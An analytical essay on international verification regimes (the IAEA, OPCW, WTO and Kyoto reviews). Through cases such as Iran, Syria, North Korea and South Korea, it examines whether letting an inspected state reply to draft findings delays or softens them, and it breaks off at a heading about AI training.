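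In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, drew attention to about 70 kg of plutonium that had built up inside a plant making reactor fuel at Tokai. The group argued that measurements of it were too uncertain to rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator replied that powder had stuck to the insides of the sealed boxes where machines handled it. The IAEA already knew about the material and did not treat it as missing, since inspectors could measure it through the walls of the boxes by counting neutrons.

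The critics' doubts about the measurements were reasonable. With an error of 15%, for example, an estimate of 70 kg could be wrong by more than 10 kg, which is enough for a bomb. A reply based only on neutron counts would not have settled the doubt. Instead, the operator cleaned out and replaced equipment, at a cost of about $100 million, and by late 1996 had reduced the hold-up to less than 10 kg. Most of the plutonium was where the operator had said it was, and it was now in containers where inspectors could measure it properly.

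The second case came from the neighbouring reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected from calculations for the incoming fuel. The shortfall was about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes that had passed through the plant. Officials said that some of the difference had gone into waste and some had decayed into another element, americium. They also questioned the original calculations, because reactor operators estimate the plutonium in used fuel rather than weighing it.

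After further work, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg in April. The IAEA said it had no sign of diversion. Part of the original figure was therefore a mistake in the plant's accounts, not in anything the inspectors had seen. The remaining 59 kg was less than 1% of the total, within the range of error one might expect for an old plant, but more than seven times the amount the agency associates with one bomb. Japan could not settle the matter as it had at the fuel plant, because nobody can retrieve plutonium that has decayed, and plutonium diluted in tanks of highly radioactive waste is hard to measure accurately.

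Nobody has produced evidence that Japan diverted any of this material, and its cooperation with inspectors makes diversion unlikely. But the belief that the 59 kg was not diverted depends more on that record of cooperation than on a test of the explanation. A less trusted government with the same accounts might have found it much harder to get the explanation accepted.

### Emissions reviews and trade disputes

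Nuclear cases are few and unusual, but governments routinely answer drafts in other systems, such as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Under the protocol, teams of experts from other countries reviewed industrialised states' greenhouse gas inventories every year. When a team found a problem that might lead it to change a state's figures, the state had six weeks to explain its method or send a revised estimate. If the answer was inadequate, the team could replace the figure with its own cautious estimate, called an adjustment. The state later had four weeks to comment on the draft report.

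Replies regularly changed results in this system. Governments recalculated emissions, added sources they had left out and supplied documents to support their methods, and review teams seldom had to impose adjustments. But most of these changes corrected the state's own mistakes. If a team says that a government has left out methane from its landfills and the government adds it, the team was right. Counting every revised figure as a reviewer's error would greatly exaggerate how often reviewers are wrong.

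A state could also use the time to fix the problem. In 2008 reviewers reported that Canada lacked a working national registry, the electronic ledger in which states hold and trade their emission allowances. Canada had set one up by the time the treaty's compliance committee considered the matter, and in June the committee decided not to proceed. Greece was less successful. In April 2008 the committee found that Greece's system for preparing inventories did not meet the treaty's requirements, and it suspended Greece from emissions trading until that November.

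A state can repair a defective registry without losing anything, because everybody wants a working registry and the old defect does no lasting harm. But a state that removes undeclared uranium while it prepares its answer may also remove evidence of what it did. A comment period that encourages repair is therefore more attractive when the purpose is accurate bookkeeping than when inspectors need to know what happened.

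The World Trade Organization lets the parties to a dispute comment on the findings themselves. A panel, usually of three people, first sends both governments the part of its report that describes the facts and arguments. It then sends them a confidential interim report with its conclusions. Either side can ask the panel to review specific parts of the interim report, and the final report must discuss the arguments made at this stage. The model timetable allows one week for these requests and two for the review.

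Panels often accept corrections to a date, a calculation or a summary of one side's argument, but they rarely reverse a conclusion. One reason is that they have already heard the parties at length before writing anything, so most of the important objections are familiar. The rules also limit what a reply can contain. In a dispute over the labelling of sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that interim review is not an appropriate time to introduce new evidence, so a government can point out that the panel misunderstood a document but cannot submit a new one.

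This probably explains much of the difference from the Kyoto reviews, where states could send new data and figures changed as a result. It also suggests that a right to comment on a draft verification finding would achieve little if the state could only argue about the wording. Both systems keep fairly good written records, and a patient researcher could count the changes from final panel reports and revised inventories. But neither organisation seems to publish how many replies changed a result, so the comparison can't be more precise than "often" and "rarely".

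### Which replies changed the inspectors' minds

The replies that did most to change a finding gave inspectors something they could check. At the Tokai fuel plant, inspectors could measure the plutonium itself. In Iran's case, the decisive evidence came from Pakistan and was valuable partly because Iran did not control it. Iran did hold the recording of the interview about magnets, but inspectors had been present at the interview and could compare the recording with their own notes.

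Giving inspectors access matters more than arguing well, because access is the best way for a state to show that an innocent explanation is true. Goldschmidt regards limits on inspectors' activities, such as environmental sampling, and refusals of access without a good reason as by far the most important signs that a state may be hiding something. He notes that inspectors met such problems in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria before the Board found each of them in non-compliance. But a refusal does not prove guilt, since South Korea had also limited access and the Board never made a formal finding against it.

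Inspectors sometimes don't need an explanation. For part of 1983 the agency could not draw conclusions about two power plants. Tempus describes how the agency solved the problem by introducing further technical measures with the agreement of the states concerned. These measures restored its ability to verify activity at the plants from then on, although new equipment cannot show what happened before it was installed.

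These cases give only limited support to the idea that inspectors should wait for a reply before reporting. The Director General told the Board about the particles at Natanz in 2003 and about those at Fordow in February 2023. The agency revised its view in later reports, after two years for Natanz and three months for Fordow. A short comment period on the original report would not have produced Pakistan's components. It would not have kept the Fordow finding private either, because Bloomberg published the news before the governors received the report. The mistake about the magnets is the clearest example of one that a few days to comment on a draft could have prevented.

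But the public seldom hears of problems settled quietly, so the known disputes probably make replies look slower and less useful than they usually are. The 1983 figures suggest this effect could be strong, since an outsider who had studied only the unresolved case would have missed more than 400 explanations that satisfied the agency.

False explanations that succeed also go unreported, because the government has no reason to mention them and the inspectors do not know they were deceived. The unreported cases therefore include an unknown number of missed violations as well as the many corrected mistakes.

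The agency could publish more without naming anybody. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the think tank FDD, notes that the implementation report for 2000 analysed the reasons for each failure to meet an inspection goal without identifying the plant or the country. The reports for 2010 and 2015 no longer included this analysis. A similar table of anomalies could list the first suspicion, the type of reply and the independent check, and separate explanations that inspectors had confirmed from those they had only failed to disprove. It would also need to include cases that the agency reopened years later, since only these would show that a satisfactory explanation had been false.

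## Whether states' replies delay findings of violation

In the longest disputes over nuclear weapons, inspectors usually reported the problem to the governing body within months of first asking the inspected state about it. Most of the delay came between that report and the member states' formal finding. Replies caused only part of the delay, because governments also refused access, laboratories needed time to analyse samples, and member states put off voting.

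A month of delay can be attributed to the right of reply only if inspectors or governors already had enough evidence to proceed but waited for the state's answer. The public record is rarely detailed enough to show exactly how much of a delay each cause accounts for, but it often shows which cause was the largest.

### Five cases from first question to finding

| Case | First question to the state | First report to the governing body | Formal finding | What the state supplied in between |
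|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | Summer 1992 | 22 February 1993 | 1 April 1993 | Talks, some reactor data and brief visits to two sites, but no samples from the suspected waste stores |
| Iran's enrichment programme | September 2002 | 17 March 2003 | 24 September 2005 | Access in stages, changing accounts, then broad admissions in October 2003 |
| Syria's Dair Alzour site | By June 2008 | 2 June 2008 | 9 June 2011 | One visit, and a claim that the building was military and non-nuclear |
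| Iran's undeclared sites | 2019 | November 2019 | 12 June 2025 | Access to three sites, a possible explanation for one and denials about the other two |
| Syria's chemical declaration | 2014 | 2014 | 21 April 2021 | Repeated amendments and many rounds of talks |

In the chemical case, the finding came from the conference of all member states, which ranks above the Executive Council.

The IAEA Board heard about each nuclear case within about eight months of the state hearing about it, and about Dair Alzour almost at once. The Board then took between two and a half and five and a half years to make a finding in the two Iranian cases and the Dair Alzour case. Even if the secretariat had reported to the Board on the day it first questioned the state, those findings would probably have come only a little sooner.

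### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea told inspectors that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, apart from a 1970s experiment that yielded a few grams. The plutonium and the waste it showed them should therefore have matched, but samples indicated that they came from different operations. More plutonium probably existed, though the samples could not show whether it was grams or kilograms.

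Hans Blix, then Director General, did not treat this as proof of cheating. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), he told the UN Security Council that states' reports contain many errors and that closer investigation normally clears them up. Such investigation resolved some of North Korea's smaller inconsistencies. To settle the larger ones, inspectors wanted samples from two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that seemed to hold waste. Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium, because separating one kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

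In September 1992 officials let inspectors into one of the two sites, a building that appeared to have a single storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed that it also had an underground floor. Other pictures from that autumn showed the second site being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs.

According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency then began explaining its concerns in detail to North Korea's atomic energy minister on 30 November, and Blix reported to the Board on 22 February. In those twelve weeks North Korea received a delegation, held long talks with an inspection team and sent the minister back to Vienna, but it never let the agency take the samples.

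Those twelve weeks are the clearest example of a delay caused by hearing the state. Blix already had the laboratory results, but he hoped that North Korea would accept an informal visit more easily than a special inspection. Findlay suggests another reason for patience, that an isolated government might simply not have understood the safeguards rules.

After receiving Blix's report, the Board gave North Korea a month to open the two sites. North Korea said it could not receive inspectors during an American and South Korean military exercise, then announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance 38 days after the report, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions.

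The Board could act this quickly because its finding rested on North Korea's refusal of access and the agency's resulting inability to rule out diversion, not on proof that hidden plutonium existed. Governors could establish the refusal by reading an exchange of letters.

### Iran from 2002 to 2005

The Iranian case began in September 2002, when the Director General, by then Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran whether it was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz. He was due to visit in October but did not get there until February 2003, according to the IAEA's first written report on the matter, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

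Later that month the agency sent Iran a list of written questions about enrichment and heavy water. Iran answered 98 days later, on 4 June. ElBaradei issued his report on 6 June, before his staff had followed up on the answers, so the late reply made the report less complete but did not delay it.

Replies did more to delay the discovery of the facts than the finding of a violation. In March inspectors noticed that a small cylinder of uranium gas was 1.9 kg lighter than Iran had declared, and Iranian officials blamed leaking valves. In October Iran admitted that it had used the gas to test centrifuges and had invented the leak to conceal this. Iran also denied having made uranium tetrafluoride, a compound from which the gas is produced, but admitted it in August after laboratory analysis in July found some in its waste.

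In November 2003, a second IAEA report titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) described a long series of breaches, including undeclared enrichment, plutonium separation and concealment. It called Iran's information "slow in coming, changing and contradictory". The Board still waited more than 22 months to make its formal finding, while European governments tried to negotiate limits on Iran's programme.

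Member states were mainly responsible for nearly two of the three years between the first question and the finding. The delay in the first fourteen months is harder to attribute, because Iran was both restricting access and giving false answers. An honest reply in March 2003 would have saved the agency months of work, but it might not have led to an earlier vote.

According to the Arms Control Association, governors hesitate because they prefer consensus, may want to give a state a chance to explain itself or return to compliance, and are often reluctant to send a case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can use its veto. Majorities have also become smaller. The finding against North Korea received 28 votes, while those against Iran in 2005, Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025 received 22, 17 and 19.

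### Dair Alzour, where the evidence went first

Israel bombed the building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010), satellite images showed large-scale work at the site by the end of October, but the agency did not receive information that the building had been a reactor until April 2008. Syria had cleared much of the site before inspectors knew to ask about a reactor. A right of reply could not have caused that loss of evidence. Governments that knew about the reactor could have reduced the loss by telling the agency sooner.

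ElBaradei informed the Board on 2 June 2008, and inspectors visited later that month. Syria then refused to let them return or see related sites. It insisted that the building had been a non-nuclear military installation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* (2011).

The Board waited three years for a better answer from Syria. Director General Yukiya Amano said when he announced the agency's conclusion in 2011 that Syria had been given "ample time" to cooperate and had not done so, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Board's resolution, which the IAEA (2011) released the same day, accepted that the building was "very likely" a reactor despite the lost information and after considering Syria's response. Syria's refusal of access caused most of the delay, but the agency added to it by continuing to ask for access instead of demanding a special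 inspection.

Syria gave a true reply only after a change of government. Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the following June the new president gave inspectors unrestricted access, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Inspectors excavated the site in August 2026. Zappei (2026), in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, reports that they found a near-complete reactor and that the Board closed the case on 9 September. The 2011 finding that the site was "very likely" a reactor was therefore right, and waiting another fifteen years for Syria's explanation would only have made it certain.

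### Iran's undeclared sites

In 2019 the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities at four places. Inspectors had already taken samples at Turquzabad, a storage site near Tehran, that February. Iran kept them out of two others, Varamin and Marivan, until the second half of 2020. The inspectors found processed uranium particles at all three. They did not sample the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

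The delay until about early 2021 was due to access and laboratory work. After that, the agency had most of its evidence but no credible explanation from Iran. In November 2022 the Board called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain the particles and give the current location of the material or contaminated equipment.

In June 2023 Iran said it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find the origin of the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, and denied any nuclear activity there. Governors then had little reason to expect a better answer, but they took two more years to make a finding. The right of reply cannot easily explain those two years. The finding rested largely on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time.

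The finding did not produce answers either. Murphy (2026) reports that the agency told member states in September 2026 that it had made no progress in Iran, the same week it announced that its questions about Syria had been resolved.

### How the agency closed Marivan without changing its mind

The agency wanted to know where particles of depleted uranium at Marivan had come from and what Iran had been doing at the site. In spring 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles, and the agency then regarded the matter as "no longer outstanding at this stage".

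The IAEA wrote in February 2025 that the evidence was still consistent with explosive experiments at the site, conducted behind protective shielding in preparation for the use of neutron detectors. It also still believed that Iran had planned to use nuclear material there in undeclared activities. Iran's reply had answered the question about the dust, and the agency had stopped pursuing the rest.

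The agency also described its questions about Lavisan-Shian as "no longer outstanding" when it closed them in January 2022. Inspectors believed that Iran had drilled a disc of uranium metal there to make flakes for chemical processing. They stopped asking because Iran gave them no information, the site was gone and many years had passed. Someone who saw only the phrase "no longer outstanding" could not tell whether a state had given a plausible answer or inspectors had stopped asking.

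Closure still has practical value for the state. The IAEA notes that the Board's November 2022 resolution referred to three undeclared sites and its June 2024 resolution referred to two. A government can therefore shorten the list of demands without persuading inspectors that it was innocent.

### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014, an OPCW team began checking the declaration for gaps. Syria amended it many times, with additions including a plant that had made the poison ricin, but new questions arose as old ones closed. By the time Assad fell, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven.

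The right of reply probably caused more delay in Syria's case than in the nuclear cases. Each amendment gave the team something to examine and gave Syria's supporters a reason to continue the talks. Some amendments were real corrections, which made it harder to say when the exchange had stopped being useful. The talks also stalled over access, because from 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts.

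Member states acted only after the secretariat's finding on the chemical attacks of March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the conference of member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

As with the reactor, the new government has been more forthcoming. Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) says the government is working with the OPCW to dispose of chemical weapons that the Assad regime stockpiled. That suggests the doubts about the old declaration were justified.

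### Late answers from states that nobody accuses

Slow replies are common. In 2012, 71 states, roughly four in ten of those under safeguards, did not answer the agency in time. Goldschmidt quotes other figures from the same leaked report. Of the declarations due that year under the Additional Protocol, 22 states sent none, another 24 left some out and a further 53 sent some late. Brazil submitted more than 180 accounting reports, or 18% of its total, over forty days late.

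The Board was then receiving separate reports on Iran and Syria. Even if both were among the 71, most of the others were not the subject of such a report. Lateness alone is therefore weak evidence of stalling. The 2012 figure is old, but outsiders have no regular series of figures to compare it with.

### Whether deadlines bring answers

Iran and the agency have twice agreed on a timetable for settling old questions. Under the work plan of August 2007, they took the questions one at a time. Within six months the agency regarded all but one as no longer outstanding, including some that had been open for years. So the timetable brought answers, at least where Iran had an explanation it was willing to give.

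The remaining and most serious topic was a set of documents that seemed to describe work on a nuclear weapon. Iran promised only that it would review the documents once it had received all of them, and then called them forgeries. The agency could not hand over everything because the governments that supplied the documents had restricted their use. The question stayed open until 2015.

That July, alongside the nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran and the agency agreed on a roadmap. Iran had a month to provide written explanations, and the two sides had to finish their exchanges by mid-October. The Arms Control Association says they completed every step on schedule. But in his final assessment, Amano said Iran had not cooperated enough to resolve some concerns, and he found some of its explanations implausible. The Board closed its consideration of the matter in December without declaring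 every issue resolved.

Iran could comply with the roadmap by completing each step, even if its answers were poor. Less than four years later, the agency was asking about Varamin, where it believes Iran processed uranium between 1999 and 2003. Still, open-ended talks had done no better in the previous twelve years, and the roadmap at least produced a written assessment.

A deadline seems to work best when inspectors already have evidence and the state faces consequences for missing it. In September 2003 the Board gave Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully. Iran made its main admissions on 9 and 21 October, when it faced incriminating laboratory results and possible referral to the Security Council. Syria faced a similar deadline in 2020 and ignored it, perhaps because it expected Russia to protect it from anything worse than losing its vote.

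### Telling clarification from stalling

Any single sign of stalling can have an innocent cause. Findlay recalls Blix saying of inspections in Iraq that one flat tyre on an escort's car is an accident, but two or three on the same trip may be serious. When a television presenter asked where he drew the line, Blix put it somewhere between one and two.

New evidence that inspectors can check is the best sign of a real clarification. Iran's admissions of October 2003 were late, but within days it showed inspectors plutonium it had separated and equipment from its laser programme. By contrast, in August 2023 Iran promised information about the containers that had stood at Turquzabad, but eighteen months later it had provided none.

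A state's revised account is more suspicious if the state offers it only after a test result rules out the old one, as Iran did in 2003. Honest states also revise their figures, so inspectors need to check whether the new version explains more than the last. In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts for a uranium conversion plant, which removed a discrepancy there. But the correction meant that a laboratory had sent the plant less uranium than Iran had declared, which left material missing from the laboratory's accounts. That October Iran said the plant's accounts needed revising again.

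Demolition matters most when it begins after a state learns of the inspectors' interest. Satellite images showed scraping at Turquzabad from November 2018, three months before inspectors took samples. The inspectors still found particles, so a clean-up does not always remove the evidence. A state with an innocent reason to demolish a building can usually wait a few weeks, and the Board can ask the state to leave the site alone as an interim measure.

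When a state sets conditions on access, it is harder to judge whether it is stalling, because some conditions protect legitimate secrets. Blix offered to discuss limiting what inspectors saw at North Korea's military sites, provided they could still take samples. A government worried only about secrecy could have negotiated over those terms. According to a United Nations document, North Korea instead agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access to the places that might have explained them.

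## Whether commenting on a draft lets a state weaken the finding

A state that cannot stop or delay a report may still try to soften it. Its chances depend on whether it can only attach comments, it can propose changes to the inspectors' text, or the wording requires its approval.

### Attached comments, proposed changes and agreed wording

In one example, inspectors test the dust in a warehouse and write in their draft, "The team found thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas." The government says an ink factory had stored drums there.

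| Design | What the final report might contain | What a reader can work out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments attached to an unchanged report | The original sentence, with the government's account of the drums in an annex | Where the two sides disagree, in their own words | Anything the secretariat removed before the state saw the text |
| Changes proposed by the state, accepted at the secretariat's discretion | "The team found thiodiglycol, which is used in ink and is also a breakdown product of mustard gas" | The secretariat's final view | Which words came from the state, and which requests failed |
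| Wording agreed with the state | "The team found traces of an industrial chemical" | What both sides could accept | Whether a missing fact was wrong, unproven or bargained away |

If a state can only attach comments, it has some reason to be careful, because governors will read its claims next to the evidence. But a real mistake stays in the report, and a busy diplomat may never read the comments in the annex.

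A state loses almost nothing by proposing changes. Suppose a government includes eight misleading requests among its genuine corrections, and an overworked secretariat has a one-in-four chance of accepting each. If the decisions are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Small requests are probably the most likely to be accepted. An official who would never delete a laboratory result might agree to change "contradicts" to "differs from".

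The secretariat can refuse to soften a finding. In 2010 Iran complained about a sentence in every report on its programme, in which the agency said it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material. Iran wanted the milder sentence that the agency uses for other states in its annual report. Findlay recounts that Director General Yukiya Amano declined, saying that no standard formula existed. Other governments know about the request because Iran made it at a Board meeting. If Iran had asked privately, in comments on a draft, and Amano had agreed, they would have seen the milder sentence but not the request.

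Requiring the inspected state to agree to a report's wording gives that state a veto. A government with something to hide has the most reason to withhold agreement, while the secretariat has a deadline to meet. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW gives an inspected state this power over a final report.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In the spring of 2004 South Korea admitted to a 1982 experiment to separate plutonium. The irradiated fuel in that experiment contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium. In August South Korea told the agency that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had used lasers in 2000 to make only about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Its enrichment averaged 10% and peaked at 77%. Inspectors then learned about 154 kg of uranium metal produced in the 1980s.

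The government said it had not known of or authorised these experiments. It said that only the institute's president had approved the laser work, and that the scientists had done the plutonium experiment merely out of curiosity.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports these explanations along with facts that fit them poorly. South Korea twice refused to let inspectors visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It admitted them in March 2004 but would not let them take samples, and still insisted that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Inspectors had also found traces of plutonium in samples from 1997. They raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged separating plutonium only in March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the result.

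A state that had controlled the draft would surely have tried to remove those passages. The report is softer in how it labels the conduct. The agency had written that Iran and Libya were in "breach" of their obligation to comply, but for South Korea it listed "failures" to report and called them "a matter of serious concern".

South Korea probably did not get that phrase by commenting on the draft. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei had already used it when he addressed the Board on 13 September, three weeks after the declaration and two months before the written report. By then the secretariat was avoiding the word "non-compliance".

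The two versions differ in one small way. In September ElBaradei expressed concern about uranium conversion, uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The matching sentence in November omits conversion and begins with a statement that the quantities were not significant. Conversion still appears in the report's list of failures. An editor may have dropped it from the conclusion because it is the least sensitive of the three activities, or because a diplomat asked, but an outside reader has no way to find out.

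The Board's text is gentler than the secretariat's. The chair's conclusion, which the IAEA (2004) published on 26 November, repeats the phrase "serious concern" but welcomes South Korea's "active cooperation" and leaves out the refused visits and the earlier denials. Governors had agreed on this conclusion among themselves, and outsiders cannot tell who conceded what, which is a weakness of any agreed text.

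A government can lobby against a referral without seeing a draft. Findlay cites reports that South Korea lobbied intensely in Washington against being sent to the Security Council alongside North Korea and Iran. The American government was divided, but its ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, adds that South Korea's part in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme made a referral embarrassing.

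### Egypt and the missing follow-up

The Egyptian case began when agency staff noticed that Egyptian scientists had published papers about work their government had never declared. The undeclared items included 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and some fuel rods enriched to 10%. Between 1990 and 2003, scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories.

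Egypt answered publicly before Director General ElBaradei reported. In a press statement of 25 January 2005, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it blamed "differing interpretations" of its safeguards obligations and said its activities were strictly peaceful. In his report of 14 February, ElBaradei called the repeated failures "a matter of concern" but did not use the word "serious". He acknowledged that the amounts were small and that scientists had published the research, but did not accept either point as an excuse.

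The report may have used the milder phrase because the facts were less serious, since it did not accuse Egypt of enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Some people suspected that ElBaradei, an Egyptian, would favour his own country. Findlay heard instead that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case because he was standing for re-election. The Egyptian government had not supported his candidacy.

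Events after the report probably did more to weaken the finding. The Board adopted no resolution and did not ask for the report to be made public, although it had done so for South Korea's. ElBaradei never sent the Board another report on Egypt. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) drew attention to a page in the agency's restricted annual report for 2008, which disclosed that Egypt had handed over more unreported nuclear material between 2004 and 2006. In its public summary for 2008, the agency announced that the original issues were no longer outstanding. For more than three years, the public record did not show that the list of failures had grown.

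### Goldschmidt's objection and the reply to it

Goldschmidt argues that both states were plainly in non-compliance and that the wording hid this. He says "in breach of its obligation to comply", the phrase applied to Libya, means the same as non-compliance, and he sees no good reason to put a state that "failed to report" enrichment in a different category. He is not persuaded by the small quantities either, because Iran had tested its centrifuges with only 1.6 kg of uranium gas and nobody on the Board called that trivial. He adds that if publication excused a failure to declare, a government could publish an obscure article about secret work and produce it when inspectors arrived.

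The Arms Control Association's *Safeguards Noncompliance* argues that the secretariat should have used the word "non-compliance" in its findings on both states. It recommends that the Board now adopt late resolutions declaring them non-compliant and send these to the Security Council for information only.

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, defends the opposite view without naming Goldschmidt. He reserves "non-compliance" for a material breach, one serious enough to concern the Security Council. A failure to declare creates an initial suspicion that the state is diverting material, and the state has to dispel it. The Board then considers how much material there was, whether it fits a plausible route to a weapon, and how well the state has cooperated. Carlson thinks that poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings contributed to the failures in South Korea and Egypt. The Arms Control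 Association's *Defining Noncompliance* traces the argument to suggestions that Australia made to the Board in 2004. Findlay thinks the late resolutions would seem like trying the two states twice.

Carlson is right that the word needs a threshold, or every late form would be a matter for the United Nations. But poor training does not explain why South Korean officials refused visits. Carlson told Findlay that the officials had turned inspectors away from one laboratory, telling them to return in a year because the Additional Protocol was not yet in force. He considered this legally defensible but suspicious. He also writes that an undeclared enrichment plant would make diversion the most likely explanation, and the agency's list of South Korea's failures includes not providing design information for "enrichment facilities". These facilities were laboratory rooms that had produced a fifth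 of a gram of enriched uranium, so his case depends largely on their small scale.

The two men disagree about what to call facts that the agency had already reported. Neither offers evidence that South Korea or Egypt changed a draft, so their dispute bears more on the discretion of the Director General and the Board than on the right of reply.

### The Douma reports

The best-known dispute over wording in chemical weapons inspections concerns an attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, near Damascus. An OPCW fact-finding mission first reached the site two weeks later. Its task was to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

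The OPCW's interim report of 6 July 2018 stated that laboratories had found no nerve agents but had found various chlorinated chemicals, whose significance the team was still studying. The final report, of 1 March 2019, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. The finding therefore became stronger between the two reports, the opposite of what one would expect if Syria had softened the text.

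Syria and Russia sent the secretariat written criticisms of the final report, and the secretariat answered in writing in May 2019. Russia argued that the scene had been staged. Russia was a close ally of Syria but commented as another member of the Convention, so only Syria's comments were a reply by an inspected state. Both states were responding to a finished report, and their comments did not change its text. The exchange therefore worked much like attached comments, except that readers had to collect the documents separately.

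The complaints about altered text came from inside the organisation. In a June 2018 email, which WikiLeaks published the following year, an inspector on the team protested that a rewritten version of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. The version that the OPCW published two weeks after the email was more cautious. A second inspector, Ian Henderson, concluded in an engineering assessment that the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The final report left this out, and the assessment leaked in May 2019.

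Director-General Fernando Arias said that Henderson's document dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate. His explanation is only partly convincing, because the final report also analysed how the cylinders had damaged the buildings. But a right of reply for Syria would not have settled an internal drafting dispute over whose engineering analysis the secretariat should rely on.

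In 2019 the journalist Jonathan Steele, relying on one of the dissenters, reported that American officials had met members of the team in July 2018 and tried to convince them that Syria had used chlorine. If true, this was improper, but the United States was not the inspected state and was not exercising a right of reply.

In February 2020, the secretariat published the results of its inquiry into the leaks. The investigators found that both inspectors had breached confidentiality. Arias said that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding mission and that the other inspector had left the organisation before most of the analysis took place. These points weaken the dissenters' authority on the final report, but the inquiry into the leaks did not examine whether managers had edited the drafts fairly.

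A separate OPCW team, which did have a mandate to identify those responsible, concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. After Bashar al-Assad's fall, medical workers who had treated the victims told the news agency AFP that Syrian security officials had pressured them to tell investigators there had been no chemical attack. By their account, the state tried to corrupt the evidence long before there was a report to comment on, so no rule about drafts would have prevented it.

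### Ways to make changes visible

Inspectorates already publish or attach states' comments in some cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* provides for attaching them in confidential annexes, and Iran has asked the IAEA to circulate notes containing its comments. A general rule requiring the agency to publish a state's comments beside the report would be new.

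An episode from Egypt suggests that the prospect of publicity might deter states from making complaints they cannot defend. After inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there in 2007 and 2008, an agency official mentioned them in a speech. The Egyptian ambassador wrote to accuse the agency of revealing secrets and getting its facts wrong. According to Findlay, ElBaradei told him that unless he withdrew the letter, the Board would receive a reply describing the incompetence that inspectors had met in Egypt. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. However, the same threat could silence a state that has a fair complaint but an embarrassing past.

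A log of changes has only been proposed for nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections. It would list each change the state requested, the state's evidence, the secretariat's decision and the reason for it. The government with eight misleading requests could then expect about two to succeed and six to be refused on record, which would make the attempt much less attractive. To protect secrets, the governing body could see the full log while the public saw only the number and type of changes. The WTO's interim review comes closest to such a log.

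The log would need to begin with the inspectors' first draft, not the copy sent to the state. John Bolton, then a senior American official, accused ElBaradei of deleting revealing details from a report on Iran in 2003. Findlay answers that the published report did contain some of what inspectors had found. With a full log, governors could have checked whether such details had been deleted. But inspectors who expect diplomats to read their first drafts may write more timidly, so the early entries might have to stay closed unless someone makes a specific complaint.

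Fixed definitions are a simpler safeguard, and the agency already uses a few. In its 2008 reports on Iran and Libya it explained that "consistent" means a state's account agrees with all the information available. "Not inconsistent" means that the agency lacks enough information to confirm the account but has nothing credible against it. A state that wanted "consistent" instead of "not inconsistent" would have to supply evidence. Findlay doubts that anyone could standardise words such as "breach" and "serious concern" in the same way, because the cases differ too much.

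The rules for routine chemical inspections already cover differing observations by inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not say who decides whether to attach them to the report. Neither nuclear model text contains a similar clause. At Douma, if the dissent and the secretariat's answer had been attached, governments would have had both arguments from the start, instead of learning of the dissent from a leak two months later. The clause would have been harder to apply to Henderson, because the secretariat did not regard him as a member of the mission. It would therefore have to say whether people who contribute analysis from outside the team can use it.

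Giving the requesting state equal access to the draft after a challenge inspection is also only a proposal. It would let a neighbour defend the thiodiglycol finding before the text was final. But the neighbour could also press for harsher language than the evidence supports, and would have more chances to see or leak confidential information. Showing it the log of accepted changes when the final report comes out would be less risky, because the neighbour would not take part in the drafting.

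## Mistakes a state could correct in findings about AI training

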